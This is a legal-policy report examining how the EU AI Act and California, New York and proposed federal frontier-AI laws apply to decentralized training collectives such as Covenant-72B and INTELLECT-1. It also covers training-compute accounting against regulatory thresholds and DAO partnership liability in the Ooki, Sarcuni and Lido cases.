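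Providers of open-source models are exempt from three duties:

- They do not have to prepare technical documentation for regulators.
- They do not have to give documentation to companies that build products on the model.
- If they are based outside the EU, they do not have to appoint an authorized representative there. Other non-EU providers must do so before they place a model on the market.

Exempt developers still need a policy for complying with EU copyright law and must publish a summary of the training content. They lose the exemption if the model poses "systemic risk", which the law presumes when training uses more than 10^25 FLOP.

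To qualify, a provider must publish the weights and information about the model's design and use, under a license that lets anyone use, change and share the model. A license limited to research does not qualify. The provider also cannot make money from access to the model, for example by offering it only on a website that charges users or shows them advertisements. The provider may charge for optional support.

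Covenant-72B's token rewards should not affect the exemption, because paying contributors is different from charging users. A network that made people spend tokens to use its model would probably lose the exemption, as would one that kept its weights private, which Pluralis hopes to do. If a future Pluralis model is large enough to fall under the AI Act, its non-EU provider will need a representative.

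The exemption reasonably spares small developers paperwork, but it removes the duty to appoint a representative, which would be the most useful duty for enforcement against a collective. Without a representative nearby to contact, European authorities have to find and write to a company or team abroad.

Some collectives could also have difficulty writing the summary of training content. Covenant AI prepared the text for its run and could describe it. Bittensor's Teutonic-I would be harder to summarize because contributors trained the winning entries privately on data of their choice. If the AI Act covers that model, its provider would have to collect information from winners who may be anonymous and may not have kept records.

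### What the Commission can enforce

The duties of general-purpose model providers began on August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. It can now demand information, evaluate a model, require a provider to reduce risks or withdraw the model, and impose fines. According to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, the Commission can evaluate a model before release. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For any provider with turnover below €500 million, the maximum is therefore €15 million, which could ruin a small startup.

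Models that reached the EU market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply. INTELLECT-1, released in 2024, would get this extra time if it were large enough for the law to cover. Covenant-72B came out in 2026, so it does not get the extra time.

The EU's AI Office, which does this work for the Commission, sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler). Its model evaluation unit had only 36 staff at the end of July (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), so the office will probably concentrate on the largest companies. It may still learn about a collective from insiders. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) describes a confidential reporting channel for people who work with AI providers, which a former team member could use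 to explain who really controls a network.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It defines a frontier developer as "a person who has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model", according to AGORA's archived copy of the text, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). New York's law, the RAISE Act, is similar. The governor signed an amendment to it in March 2026, and the amended law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. The table compares the two laws, using the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* for the amended text.

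| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of "person" | Not defined | Includes an association, a joint venture or a "group of persons acting in concert" |
| Test for a large developer | Over $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, including affiliates | The same |
| Deadline for reporting a serious safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
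| Who can receive that penalty | Large developers only | Large developers only |

Both laws apply only above 10^26 FLOP, far more than any collective has used, so their effect on collectives is still hypothetical.

The word "initiated" is useful to regulators because Prime Intellect, which started the INTELLECT-1 training run, could not avoid being the model's developer by pointing out that sponsors owned the machines. The definition also requires that "the person" has used, or intends to use, the qualifying amount of computing power, which fits a coordinator who planned the whole run much better than a contributor who supplied eight GPUs.

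It is less clear whether California's law covers a group with no company behind it. The law plainly treats companies as persons, since its revenue test counts a developer's affiliates, which it also defines as "persons". Courts must also interpret the law liberally in line with its purposes, so a court could decide that an unregistered group is a person, but that argument is much easier to make under New York's wording.

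Even in New York, a prosecutor would have to show that the contributors acted in concert. Psyche's approved contributors knowingly joined a project run by Nous Research, which is fairly good evidence that they did. People who separately connected machines to an open network to earn tokens could argue that they had no common plan, and the state would answer that they all knowingly worked on the same model. The law covers models developed, deployed or operated even partly in New York, so a single contributor there might be enough to bring a training run within its scope.

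The revenue test is a bigger obstacle. Every frontier developer must publish a short report when it releases a model, disclose serious safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risks. Large developers must also write and follow a detailed safety framework. Civil penalties apply only to them, so a smaller developer could ignore its basic duties without risking a fine under either law. Prime Intellect's annualized revenue in July 2026 was about a fifth of the threshold for a large developer.

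A collective can also have rich contributors and hardly any revenue of its own. The contributors' revenue counts toward the collective's only if they are affiliates, meaning that one party controls the other or a third party controls both. Supplying machines for a test did not make Oracle an affiliate of Nous Research. New York's definition of a person complicates this, because if the contributors, acting as a group, are the developer, a prosecutor might try to count all of their revenue. That reading would make a tiny project "large" as soon as a big cloud company joined, so a court might prefer to count only what the group earned together.

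### No federal statute yet

By late November 2026, Congress had not passed a law overriding state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). In December 2025, President Trump issued an executive order directing the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a policy statement in which it argues that federal rules already displace some state laws. The Electronic Privacy Information Center argues that neither the president nor the agency has the power to cancel state laws.

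The main bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would use yet another word, defining a frontier developer as an "entity" that trained a frontier model or initiated its training. The bill's definitions do not explain what an entity is. A large developer would need both more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the previous three years. Renting the GPUs for Covenant-72B would have cost less than an eight-hundredth of that $1 billion.

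As introduced, the bill would stop states from placing new duties on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. That could make New York's clause about groups acting in concert much less useful in practice. In November the bill's cosponsor Lori Trahan proposed letting more protective state laws survive, Broadband Breakfast reports. A Senate draft would override state laws but also impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). Meanwhile, the states have continued to act. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that a frontier safety bill passed in Illinois.

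### Applying the definitions to the four cases

The table leaves aside whether each model is large enough for the laws to apply.

| Case | Who published the weights | Likely EU provider | Who trained it or initiated the training |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Prime Intellect | Prime Intellect | Prime Intellect |
| Psyche (Consilience) | Contributors uploaded copies during the run; one public copy is in an account named PsycheFoundation | Nous Research, or possibly a foundation | Nous Research |
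| Covenant-72B | Covenant AI | Covenant AI | Covenant AI |
| Network without an operator | Anyone with a complete copy | Unclear, perhaps nobody | Founders for the first model; perhaps nobody for later ones |

The providers of INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B are fairly easy to identify, because each team published its model under its own name. It is unclear where Covenant AI is legally based, which would make a fine harder to collect but does not change who the provider is. Covenant AI's departure from Bittensor does not change that either, because the company had already released the model.

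In the case of Psyche, the name on the account could affect who counts as the provider. If a registered foundation has Nous Research develop a model and then publishes it under the foundation's name, the foundation is the provider under one of the Commission's examples. Nous could then argue that it was only a supplier. A group might even set up a foundation with few assets to take on the legal duties. But the foundation would have to have actually commissioned the model, and an account name is weak evidence of that. Nous made the main decisions about the run, so it is the most likely coordinator and therefore the most likely provider.

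Contributors who upload checkpoints as part of the run are unlikely to be providers, because they are helping to distribute a model that Nous designed, much as an employee might upload a model for a company. A contributor who took a copy and released it commercially under a new brand would be harder to classify. The European Commission normally treats someone who changes another developer's model as a new provider only if the change is substantial. As a rough guide, a change is substantial if the extra training uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original model.

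### A model with no provider

Suppose anonymous founders release training software and then disappear. The software picks the data by a fixed rule, and several hundred contributors train a model. Every node holds a complete copy of the model. Someone then uploads the weights to a public site from a throwaway account.

No one here fits the EU definition easily. The contributors developed the model together but did not place it on the market. The uploader made it available but may have done little or none of the training, and may not have been acting commercially. The website only hosted the file. The network might count as an "other body", but it has no officers, makes no common decisions, and has nobody to receive a request for information or pay a fine on its behalf. The founders wrote the software, which is not obviously the same as developing every model that people later train with it.

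Defenders of the law can reply that somebody eventually has to offer the model to the public, and that this party can take on the duties. The Commission's guidelines partly support this. A model counts as on the EU market once a company builds it into a product and sells the product there. If the original developer excluded the EU, that company already becomes the model's provider, and the Commission says it wants every general-purpose model used in the EU to comply. Applying the same rule to models with no identifiable developer would be a modest extension. The company would also have any duties that the AI Act places on the product itself.

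Treating the company that sells a product as the developer works well for commercial products, but it assigns responsibility only after the model has been trained. Nobody would have been responsible for assessing risks during training, and the company may be unable to summarize training data it did not choose. This approach also does little about people who download the weights and run them privately, since no company is selling them anything.

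In California and New York, publishing a model does not make someone its developer, so a person who uploads a frontier model that others trained has no duties as a frontier developer under either state's law. New York's law also refers to "any person" who deploys or operates a large frontier model without filing a required disclosure, but the section requires that disclosure only from large frontier developers. The state could instead treat the contributors as a group acting in concert, but before seeking a penalty it would have to identify some of them and show that the group had over $500 million in revenue.

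California's Department of Technology must assess by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, whether to recommend changes to the state's definitions. Among other things, it must consider whether outsiders can verify who the law covers, which would be especially difficult for a network with no operator.

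## Counting pooled compute against legal thresholds

AI laws apply different duties to models of different sizes, measured mainly by the FLOP used in training. Covenant-72B was trained with 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, which is enough for the EU's basic rules to apply but far below the amounts that trigger stricter ones.

| Training compute above | Where | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | EU guidelines | The Commission normally treats a model that generates text, speech, images or video as general-purpose, so its provider has the basic duties on copyright, training data and documentation. |
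| 10^25 FLOP | EU AI Act | The law presumes systemic risk. The provider must notify the Commission, test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. The open-source exemptions end. |
| 10^26 FLOP | California, and New York from January 1, 2027 | The model is a frontier model, and its developer must publish a report at release and disclose serious safety incidents. |

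New York's act originally had a second test, computing costs above $100 million, but the final version covers the same models as California's, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026, mainly to postpone its rules for high-risk AI systems. The law firm DLA Piper lists the rules for general-purpose models among those still in place. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the changes, found that the amendment rolled back nothing already in force. The 10^25 threshold had applied since August 2025, so it should still stand.

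The Commission can adjust the 10^25 threshold itself. Ansari cites a proposal to raise it to 10^26 and review it regularly, because the computation behind frontier models has doubled about every six months. Ansari also cites the opposite complaint, that 10^25 is too high to catch some risky models because developers can now build strong reasoning models with less computation. Raising the threshold would leave collectives even further below the level at which the stricter duties apply.

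Neither EU threshold is absolute. The provider of a model above 10^25 can try to show that the model does not match the most advanced ones, and the Commission can designate a model below that threshold as a systemic risk. The 10^23 threshold is a rule of thumb based on the compute typically used to train a model with a billion parameters. A model above it is not general-purpose if it cannot do a wide range of tasks competently. Consilience was above this threshold when it scored no better than chance on MMLU, so Nous Research could argue that this version was exempt. If Teutonic-I's high MMLU score is genuine, its provider could not avoid the law just because nobody knows how much compute went into training it.

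### What the EU counts

The European Commission uses two definitions of training compute. For the 10^23 threshold, a provider counts only the compute that directly contributed to updating the model's weights. For the 10^25 threshold, it counts all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. That includes compute used to generate private training data, even data the provider discards. In the Commission's example, a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten counts the compute for all 100, because it needed them all to find those ten.

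Several kinds of work stay out of the cumulative total:

- evaluations and other purely diagnostic tests
- experiments that only taught the researchers something
- generation of training data that is publicly accessible
- training of a "parent" model whose outputs the new model learns from
- training of auxiliary models, such as those that score answers during reinforcement learning

A provider may choose its own method of estimation, as long as it believes the result is accurate to within 30% and records its assumptions. The Commission describes two common methods. The hardware-based method multiplies the number of chips (N), the time they ran in seconds (L), their peak speed (H) and the average share of that speed they achieved (U):

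FLOP = N × L × H × U

The architecture-based method calculates training compute from the model and its data. For most large language models that use all their parameters for every token, the formula simplifies to 6 × parameters × tokens.

### The count for Covenant-72B

The architecture-based method gives the total stated earlier, which is nearly five times the 10^23 threshold. The 10^25 threshold is 21 times that total, and the 10^26 threshold is 210 times it. Covenant AI later trained the chat version on 14.8 billion tokens, which adds only about 1.3% to the total.

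The hardware-based method is much less certain for an open network. If 136 B200 GPUs, the average for the accepted contributors, trained for 20 minutes in each of 6,190 rounds, they could have performed 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP at a peak of about 2.25 × 10^15 FLOP per second each. The 50% utilization assumed in the Commission's worked examples would give 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP, more than twice the architecture-based figure. The two methods agree only if utilization was about 21%. Lidin and colleagues note that some participants supplied more than the expected eight GPUs, so 136 is a minimum.

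Both results put Covenant-72B between 10^23 and 10^25, but a difference as large as the one between them could decide which duties apply to a run near a threshold. A coordinator knows the size of its model and how much text the network processed, but it must rely on contributors to report their hardware accurately. The architecture-based method is therefore better for most collectives.

### Rejected, repeated and supporting work

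Covenant-72B's validator rejected about three in ten submitted updates. These do not count toward the 10^23 threshold, because they never changed the model. Whether they count toward the cumulative total is less clear. They resemble the 90 discarded samples that count in the Commission's example, since the validator needed extra submissions to choose the best ones. But that example concerns training data, and the Commission also excludes failed experiments. SparseLoCo's error feedback adds a complication, because part of the work from a rejected round could still reach the model in a later message.

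If every rejected contributor did a full round of training, including their work would raise Covenant-72B's total by 44%, to 6.9 × 10^23 FLOP, which is still only about one-fifteenth of the 10^25 threshold. At the same rejection rate, counting rejected work would change the legal outcome only for a run with between about 7 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP of accepted work.

Gauntlet may assign overlapping text to different contributors, and the computation spent training on that text counts each time. In one of the Commission's examples, a model is trained 164 times on the same 61 billion tokens, and the calculation uses the full 10 trillion tokens. Work that nodes repeat only to check one another, as in the method Psyche's designers tried, is closer to a diagnostic test and probably does not count.

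The validator's work falls between those categories. It measures the model's performance, which sounds diagnostic, but its scores decide which updates enter the model. Validation probably uses little compute. If the validator tested five submissions per round, making four passes over 192 texts for each, it would add a little over 1% to the round's computation. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) recommends counting rules that do not discourage developers from reducing risks. By that standard, regulators should exclude validation, because counting it would move a network closer to a threshold when it checked its contributors more carefully.

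Reinforcement learning makes the choice of definition much more important. Generating answers does not directly change the weights, so the narrow count appears to exclude it. But it does contribute to the model's capabilities, and including it would multiply the total for INTELLECT-2's cluster by about 5.5, since the contributors did most of the computation. A literal reading would still exclude the compute used to generate answers that the network made public. The Commission makes that exclusion because public synthetic data may be impossible to tell apart from other public data, a reason that hardly applies to a network that generated the answers itself.

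### Building on another group's model

If the original provider keeps training its model, or another party does so on its behalf, the added compute counts toward the same total. Under the Commission's guideline, an unrelated group that modifies the model becomes a provider if the modification uses more than one-third of the original training compute.

INTELLECT-2 almost certainly falls below the one-third threshold, so Prime Intellect would not become a provider by modifying QwQ-32B. Alibaba built QwQ-32B on its Qwen2.5 series, which it had trained on up to 18 trillion tokens, so the original model took roughly 6 × 32 billion × 18 trillion, or 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP. A third of that is 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP. To reach it through weight updates alone, Prime Intellect would have had to train on about 6 trillion tokens of answers, or 21 million for each of its 285,000 problems. Also counting the compute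 used to generate the answers would lower that figure to about 4 million, which is still implausible.

If a group cannot learn or estimate the original model's training compute, the Commission substitutes a threshold of 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP (a third of 10^23), or 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the original model poses systemic risk. Training a 32-billion-parameter model to the lower threshold would take about 170 billion tokens, so a large reinforcement-learning project could conceivably reach it.

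The Commission uses a fraction because the same modification takes more computation on a larger model. The computation a group can use without taking on duties therefore also grows with the size of the original. If a developer released the weights of a model as large as Grok 4, a modifier would have to use about 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP to exceed the one-third threshold, about 350 times what Covenant-72B took. Ansari cites an estimate that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the original computation, so a collective could give a powerful open-weight model a dangerous new capability and remain far below a third. The Commission could still treat such a group as a provider, because its underlying test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. But it would need evidence about the model itself, since the computation used would be below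 the threshold.

When a group that becomes a provider builds on existing weights, it must include the computation used to train them in its cumulative total. If the original model posed systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified model does too.

New York also counts compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The text published by the New York State Senate adds the original training run to any modifications that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". A collective that fine-tunes a model could therefore have to count all the compute used to train it. But a court would have to reconcile this passage with the requirement that a frontier developer itself have used, or intend to use, more than the threshold amount. That requirement suggests that a small group should not become a frontier developer just because it modifies a model that another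 company trained.

### Notifying the Commission in advance

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing 10^25 FLOP, or of learning that it will. The rule assumes that developers plan large runs and set aside the computing power beforehand. The Commission therefore expects a provider to estimate the total before the main training run begins. If the estimate is below 10^25, the provider must track the total during training. In the notification, the provider gives the amount to two significant figures and explains how it reached that figure.

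Covenant AI could not reserve computing power that belonged to other people, and it had to extend its training schedule when too few of them joined. This is a smaller problem for advance notification than it seems, because the total compute depends on the model's size and the amount of training text, and Covenant AI chose both. Low participation made the finishing date harder to predict but barely changed the planned total.

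Plans can still be badly wrong. Nous Research moved on from Consilience after 6% of the planned training. Had the plan been above 10^25, Nous would have had to notify the Commission of a model it never finished. An unnecessary notification is mostly a nuisance. It would be more serious if an open-ended run grew past the threshold because far more contributors joined than planned.

At Covenant-72B's speed, a run would need about four and a half years to reach 10^25 FLOP, leaving plenty of time to notice that it was approaching the threshold. A network as fast as Folding@home at its peak would take about seven weeks, and could do nearly 30% of that computation during the two-week notification period. A coordinator that waited until the run crossed the threshold could therefore notify on time and still leave the Commission little opportunity to act before training ended. Coordinators of open-ended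 runs could reduce this risk by setting a maximum number of tokens in advance and notifying the Commission before raising it.

In California and New York, a frontier developer can be someone who has started training a model and "intends to use" more than 10^26 FLOP. Jacob Steeves, for example, planned a 1-trillion-parameter model on Bittensor. Training it on 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb, would take about 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP if every token passed through the whole model. If Steeves had begun that run, officials could have argued that he was a frontier developer from the first day. He could have replied that New York defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with the qualifying amount of compute, and that no such model existed yet.

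### Who knows the total

A Covenant-72B contributor whose work was accepted in every round would have done about 2.8 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a third of the lowest EU threshold. Most contributors did less. They could not have worked out the model's legal category from their own electricity bills and rental invoices.

Contributors could, however, have estimated the total from shared information. They all had the same batch size and downloaded the accepted updates. Multiplying the average number of accepted contributions per round by the tokens in each and the number of rounds gives about 1.2 trillion tokens, only 12% above the published total. An official with access to the same records could make this calculation without asking Covenant AI. Outsiders usually have much less information when a company trains a model privately. Epoch AI's figure for Claude Opus 4, for example, is speculative.

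The calculation shows how much work the network accepted, assuming that contributors followed the rules, but it does not prove that each one performed every operation. It also depends on the design of the run and would be impossible for Teutonic-I, whose contributors trained privately. A coordinator that wants to know its total compute has to decide before training begins what contributors must record.

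A network without an operator could have excellent public records of the compute it used but nobody legally required to add it up or notify the Commission.

### Counting by model or by site

All three thresholds apply to a model's total computation, wherever it took place, but much of the proposed monitoring works site by site. For example, *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) defines compute accounting as estimating how much computation one customer uses on a particular cluster. Cloud companies already keep billing records that make this fairly easy. Ansari's review suggests that reporting limits applied only to individual sites may miss training dispersed across many sites.

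The obvious remedy is to require one total per model and make the coordinator responsible for it. A coordinator could publish the model's size, the tokens processed, the work it rejected and any computation used to generate data. This would take little extra work for a run like Covenant-72B, which already kept much of that information. It would also spare contributors from filing separate reports that reveal little about the whole model. But officials would depend on the coordinator's honesty. Ansari found that the EU, the United States and the UK had all relied on developers' figures and had no independent technical way to check them.

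Checking the total against records from many sites would be harder. Cloud companies would have to share information about their customers, which could expose business plans and conflict with privacy law, especially when the data crossed borders. They would also need a common way to identify a training run, because a bill for GPU time does not show which model the customer was training. Ansari describes a proposal to limit the intrusion by having cloud companies track only chip-hours and flag large totals, without looking at customers' data or code. But cloud records do not cover machines that contributors own, so a collective with many private machines would still have gaps in its count.

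Meters built into AI chips could cover those machines in principle. Nvidia's H100 already has counters for its operations, but they were designed to find technical faults, and their counts would be weak evidence if an owner wanted to falsify them. No working prototype of a secure meter exists yet. Ansari cites an estimate that developing one would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to have them. A meter would also need a way to link the operations it counted to a particular model.

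Political objections may be harder to overcome than the engineering problems. Only a few countries make advanced chips, and others may not want the United States or its allies to control hardware that monitors computing inside their borders. Detailed records could also help an oppressive government find people training models it dislikes. These drawbacks are hard to justify for today's collectives, which are still far below 10^25 FLOP. For now, regulators would have most of what they need if the coordinator published the total compute used, with enough detail for others to repeat the calculation.

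## When token holders answer for a protocol

The AI statutes place few duties on small training runs, but ordinary liability applies regardless of how much compute a run uses. Anyone harmed by a small run can sue whoever was responsible for it. If the group behind the run never registered a company, its members may have to pay the damages themselves. Federal judges in California have considered whether members are personally liable in cases about DAOs that ran financial services, and their rulings are the closest guide to what the token holders of a training network might owe.

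### Partners by default

Under California law, two or more people who carry on a business for profit as co-owners form a general partnership, "whether or not the persons intend to form a partnership". They do not have to sign or file anything. Other US states have similar rules.

General partners are jointly and severally liable, so a creditor can collect a partnership's entire debt from any one of them. Suppose four friends run a courier business without forming a company, and one causes a $1 million accident while making a delivery. If the business has $100,000 and only one partner has savings, that partner may have to pay the other $900,000 and then try to recover some of it from the rest. A shareholder in a company would normally lose only the price of the shares.

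A right to take part in managing the business is the main sign that someone is a partner. Sharing profits is also evidence of partnership, but California does not require it. A partner does not need to control the whole business. Companies can be partners, so a venture capital firm cannot avoid liability just because it is a company.

### Ooki DAO and the missing defendant

The bZx Protocol was software for making leveraged bets on cryptocurrency prices. Its founders, Tom Bean and Kyle Kistner, ran it through a company called bZeroX, which had keys that let it change the code, pause trading and move users' funds. In August 2021 the founders handed control to a DAO, later renamed Ooki DAO, whose token holders voted on how to use the keys. Kistner said publicly that the founders would be unable to comply with regulators' demands because "we've given it all to the community".

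In September 2022 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US derivatives regulator, settled with the company and its founders and sued the DAO for running an unregistered trading platform. According to Skadden's *CFTC Settles Claims* (2022), the CFTC counted token holders as members in its complaint only if they had voted on governance. Ifrah Law quotes the agency as calling voting an "unambiguous way" of joining the group.

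In *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Ooki DAO* (2022), the CFTC could not find an address or an officer to serve, so it delivered its complaint through the help chat box and discussion forum on the DAO's website. Four outside groups, including the investment firms Paradigm and Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), argued that a DAO is a technology and that nobody can sue a technology. Judge William Orrick of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California answered that the agency was suing the people who controlled the keys. He treated them as an unincorporated association, a group that people join by mutual consent for a common purpose. His description of the members was broader than the CFTC's and included holders who never voted, because he could see no reason to hold a token except to be able to vote.

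Nobody appeared in court for the DAO. Jason Civalleri, a lawyer at the crypto investment firm Grayscale, explained in Blockworks' *Ooki DAO loses to CFTC after refusal to contest case* that anyone who defended it could have been identified as a member and held personally liable. Because no one defended the case, Judge Orrick entered a default judgment in *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Ooki DAO* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2023), imposing a penalty of $643,542 and ordering the website taken down. The order also covered companies that hosted the site or registered its domain name, according to the CFTC (2023), so it could take effect without the DAO's cooperation.

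The judgment is weaker evidence about individual token holders. Orrick had to assume the CFTC's factual claims were true, and he imposed the penalty on the DAO rather than on any named holder. Kramer Levin's *Ooki DAO Default Judgment* also points out that Orrick described the membership when deciding whether the DAO had received the complaint. He may not have meant it to decide who must pay.

### Two lawsuits against investors

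The same software led to a private lawsuit. In November 2021, a hacker sent one of the DAO's developers an infected Word document and obtained a key that gave access to users' funds. Users lost about $55 million, and nineteen of them sued for negligence. In *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO* (2023), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of California allowed the case to continue against Kistner and two investment firms, Hashed and AGE.

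The judge accepted, for that stage of the case, that everyone who held the DAO's token was a partner. The defendants called this a radical extension of partnership law that would give every holder unlimited liability. The judge replied that the founders could have registered a company and had chosen not to. This is a good answer to the founders but less convincing for someone who bought a few tokens later. Dechert's *Federal Court Holds DAO Members Can Be Treated as General Partners* warns against hasty conclusions, since the judge had to accept the users' version of the facts.

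A 2024 ruling about Lido DAO was narrower. Lido pools people's cryptocurrency, uses it to help run the Ethereum blockchain, and keeps 5% of the rewards. Andrew Samuels bought about 132 of its tokens, sold them at a loss and sued, arguing that Lido should have registered them as securities. One founder lived in Cyprus, another in the Cocos (Keeling) Islands, and the third's whereabouts were unknown. Because they were hard to reach, Samuels also sued four investment firms as Lido's partners.

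In *Samuels v. Lido DAO*, a company called Dolphin CL appeared in court to argue for dismissal, describing Lido as software that runs without human management. A proposal on Goverland would pay Dolphin 200,000 DAI (a cryptocurrency worth about a dollar per unit) for this work, without any admission that Lido was a legal person. Lido is hard to describe as only software if it can consider hiring a company to defend it. Chhabria (2024) rejected Dolphin's argument because the complaint alleged that Lido had a treasury, voting members and more than 70 employees.

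Judge Vince Chhabria then considered what each firm had allegedly done:

- Paradigm had bought 10% of the tokens and guided Lido's development, so it stayed in the case.
- a16z had spent $70 million and announced that it would take part in governance. It stayed too.
- Dragonfly had spent $25 million, then used its votes to help approve a sale of more tokens to itself. Chhabria found this a closer call but kept the firm in the case.
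- Robot Ventures had bought an unknown number of tokens. Samuels did not allege that it had taken part in governance, so Chhabria dismissed the claim against it.

Samuels argued that only holders able to take a meaningful part in running the business were partners. Chhabria found this plausible, but left open whether the evidence would support a smaller group or a larger one, perhaps including everyone who had voted. The table compares how the three cases treated different holders.

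| | Ooki DAO | *Sarcuni* | *Samuels* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small holder who never votes | Member, at least for delivering the complaint | Partner | Not automatically a partner |
| Small holder who votes | Member | Partner | Not a partner on Samuels's theory |
| Investment firms | Not sued | Two stayed in the case | Three stayed, one left |
| Stage of the ruling | Default judgment | Before the evidence | Before the evidence |

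Miles Jennings, general counsel of a16z's crypto arm, objected in The Defiant's *California Rules Governance Participants Are Liable for Lido DAO's Actions* that even posting in a forum could now make someone liable. The ruling only partly supports this, since the three remaining firms had made large investments as well as taking part. *Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Treated as General Partnership for Liability Purposes*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, also warns that people who buy tokens later could take on the group's old debts. Chhabria noted that partners might not be liable for acts before they joined, but did not decide the point.

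None of these rulings followed a trial. The latest development listed in Law360's coverage, *Samuels v. Lido DAO et al*, is a law firm's January 2025 request to help lead the case for investors. Such a claim can fail before a court considers who the partners are. In another case, a California appeals court in 2026 upheld a judgment for the Dfinity Foundation, a Swiss nonprofit, against a token buyer who could not show, among other things, that the foundation had transferred the tokens to buyers. Cravath's *Dfinity’s Appellate Win Affirming Summary Judgment in Securities Class Action* (2026) describes the result from the winning side. Partners owe only what the partnership owes, so Samuels too must prove that Lido broke the law before he can collect from its investors.

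### Code that nobody controls

The argument that a network is only software is stronger when nobody can change the software. In 2022 the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, a set of smart contracts that mix cryptocurrency deposits to make them harder to trace. Its developers had permanently given up the power to change some of the contracts. In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024), a federal appeals court held that those contracts were not property that the Treasury could block, because nobody could own or control them. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

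The people behind Tornado Cash did not get the same protection. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted Roman Storm, one of the developers, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business. The jury could not agree on the money laundering and sanctions charges, and Storm asked the judge to overturn the conviction. Anonymity is not dependable protection either. In September 2026 an appeals court upheld Roman Sterlingov's conviction for operating another mixing service, Bitcoin Fog. Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction* reports that the court found the forensic evidence linking Sterlingov to the service reliable enough.

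A training network could use unchangeable contracts to admit and pay nodes. The people who prepared the data, adjusted the training and published the model could still be liable for what they did, even if no court could treat the contracts as their property. Existing networks do not use unchangeable contracts this way. The Opentensor Foundation's keyholders can change Bittensor's software, much as Ooki's token holders could change theirs.

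### Registering the group

A group can avoid most partnership liability by registering, and some states have created forms for DAOs. JD Supra's *DAO or Dare* mentions laws in Wyoming and Utah. The main options for a training network are:

- Wyoming's DAO company is a limited liability company whose members can manage it through smart contracts. Members normally risk only what they put in. The company needs an agent in Wyoming who can receive legal papers.
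- Wyoming's decentralized unincorporated nonprofit association needs at least 100 members and a nonprofit purpose. It can earn money and pay people reasonably for their work, but it cannot pay profits to members as dividends. This suits a network that pays contributors and gives its models away.
- An offshore foundation protects token holders less well if they still run the business themselves. Lido's founders had set up companies, but the companies' own documents denied that they controlled Lido, so Chhabria did not accept them as a substitute for a partnership.

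None of these forms protects people from claims over their own negligence. A member who knowingly added dangerous material to the training data could still be sued. Registration also gives courts someone to contact, which some founders may not want.

Congress has given software developers some protection from financial regulation. The GENIUS Act of July 2025 regulates stablecoins, cryptocurrencies designed to keep a steady value. It excludes people who only develop blockchain software from its definition of a digital asset service provider. In the same month, the House of Representatives passed the broader CLARITY Act, which would protect developers who do not control users' funds. Such provisions help people accused of running a financial business without a license, as Storm was, but they do not stop co-owners of an unregistered business from being partners under state law.

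### Whether a training token makes its holders partners

Receiving tokens for GPU work does not in itself make someone a partner. Partnership law distinguishes a share of profits from payment for services, and a contributor who earns tokens by training models looks more like a contractor than a co-owner. Contributors may be liable for other reasons, but their work gives them no more say in the business than any other holder of the same number of tokens.

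Voting matters more, provided the votes decide something important. Lido's token holders chose who would do the work that earned its income. Bittensor had no on-chain voting in mid-2026, so its ordinary token holders had much less influence. A validator that used a large stake to choose whose work entered a model would be closer to a manager. Steeves's plan to tie control of a subnet to locked tokens would also bring the subnet's largest holders closer to being partners.

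The requirement of a business for profit is harder to meet. Lido was earning about $50 million a year in fees, according to Samuels, while Covenant AI gave its model away and Bittensor's software paid the contributors. Holders may have hoped that a successful model would raise the token's price, but that is different from running a business together. A network that sold access to its models would look much more like Lido. California does not make members of a nonprofit association liable just for belonging to it, although a claimant could still sue the association itself.

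A claimant would also have to show an injury that negligence law covers. In *Sarcuni*, the users had deposited money with a service that told them not to worry about hacking, even though earlier attacks had taken about $9 million. That relationship mattered because California usually does not allow negligence claims for purely financial losses. People harmed by a model often have no dealings with the network that trained it. The rule would not block a claim for physical injury, but the claimant would still have to show that the training caused the harm. Covenant-72B's developers could answer that better models were already free to download.

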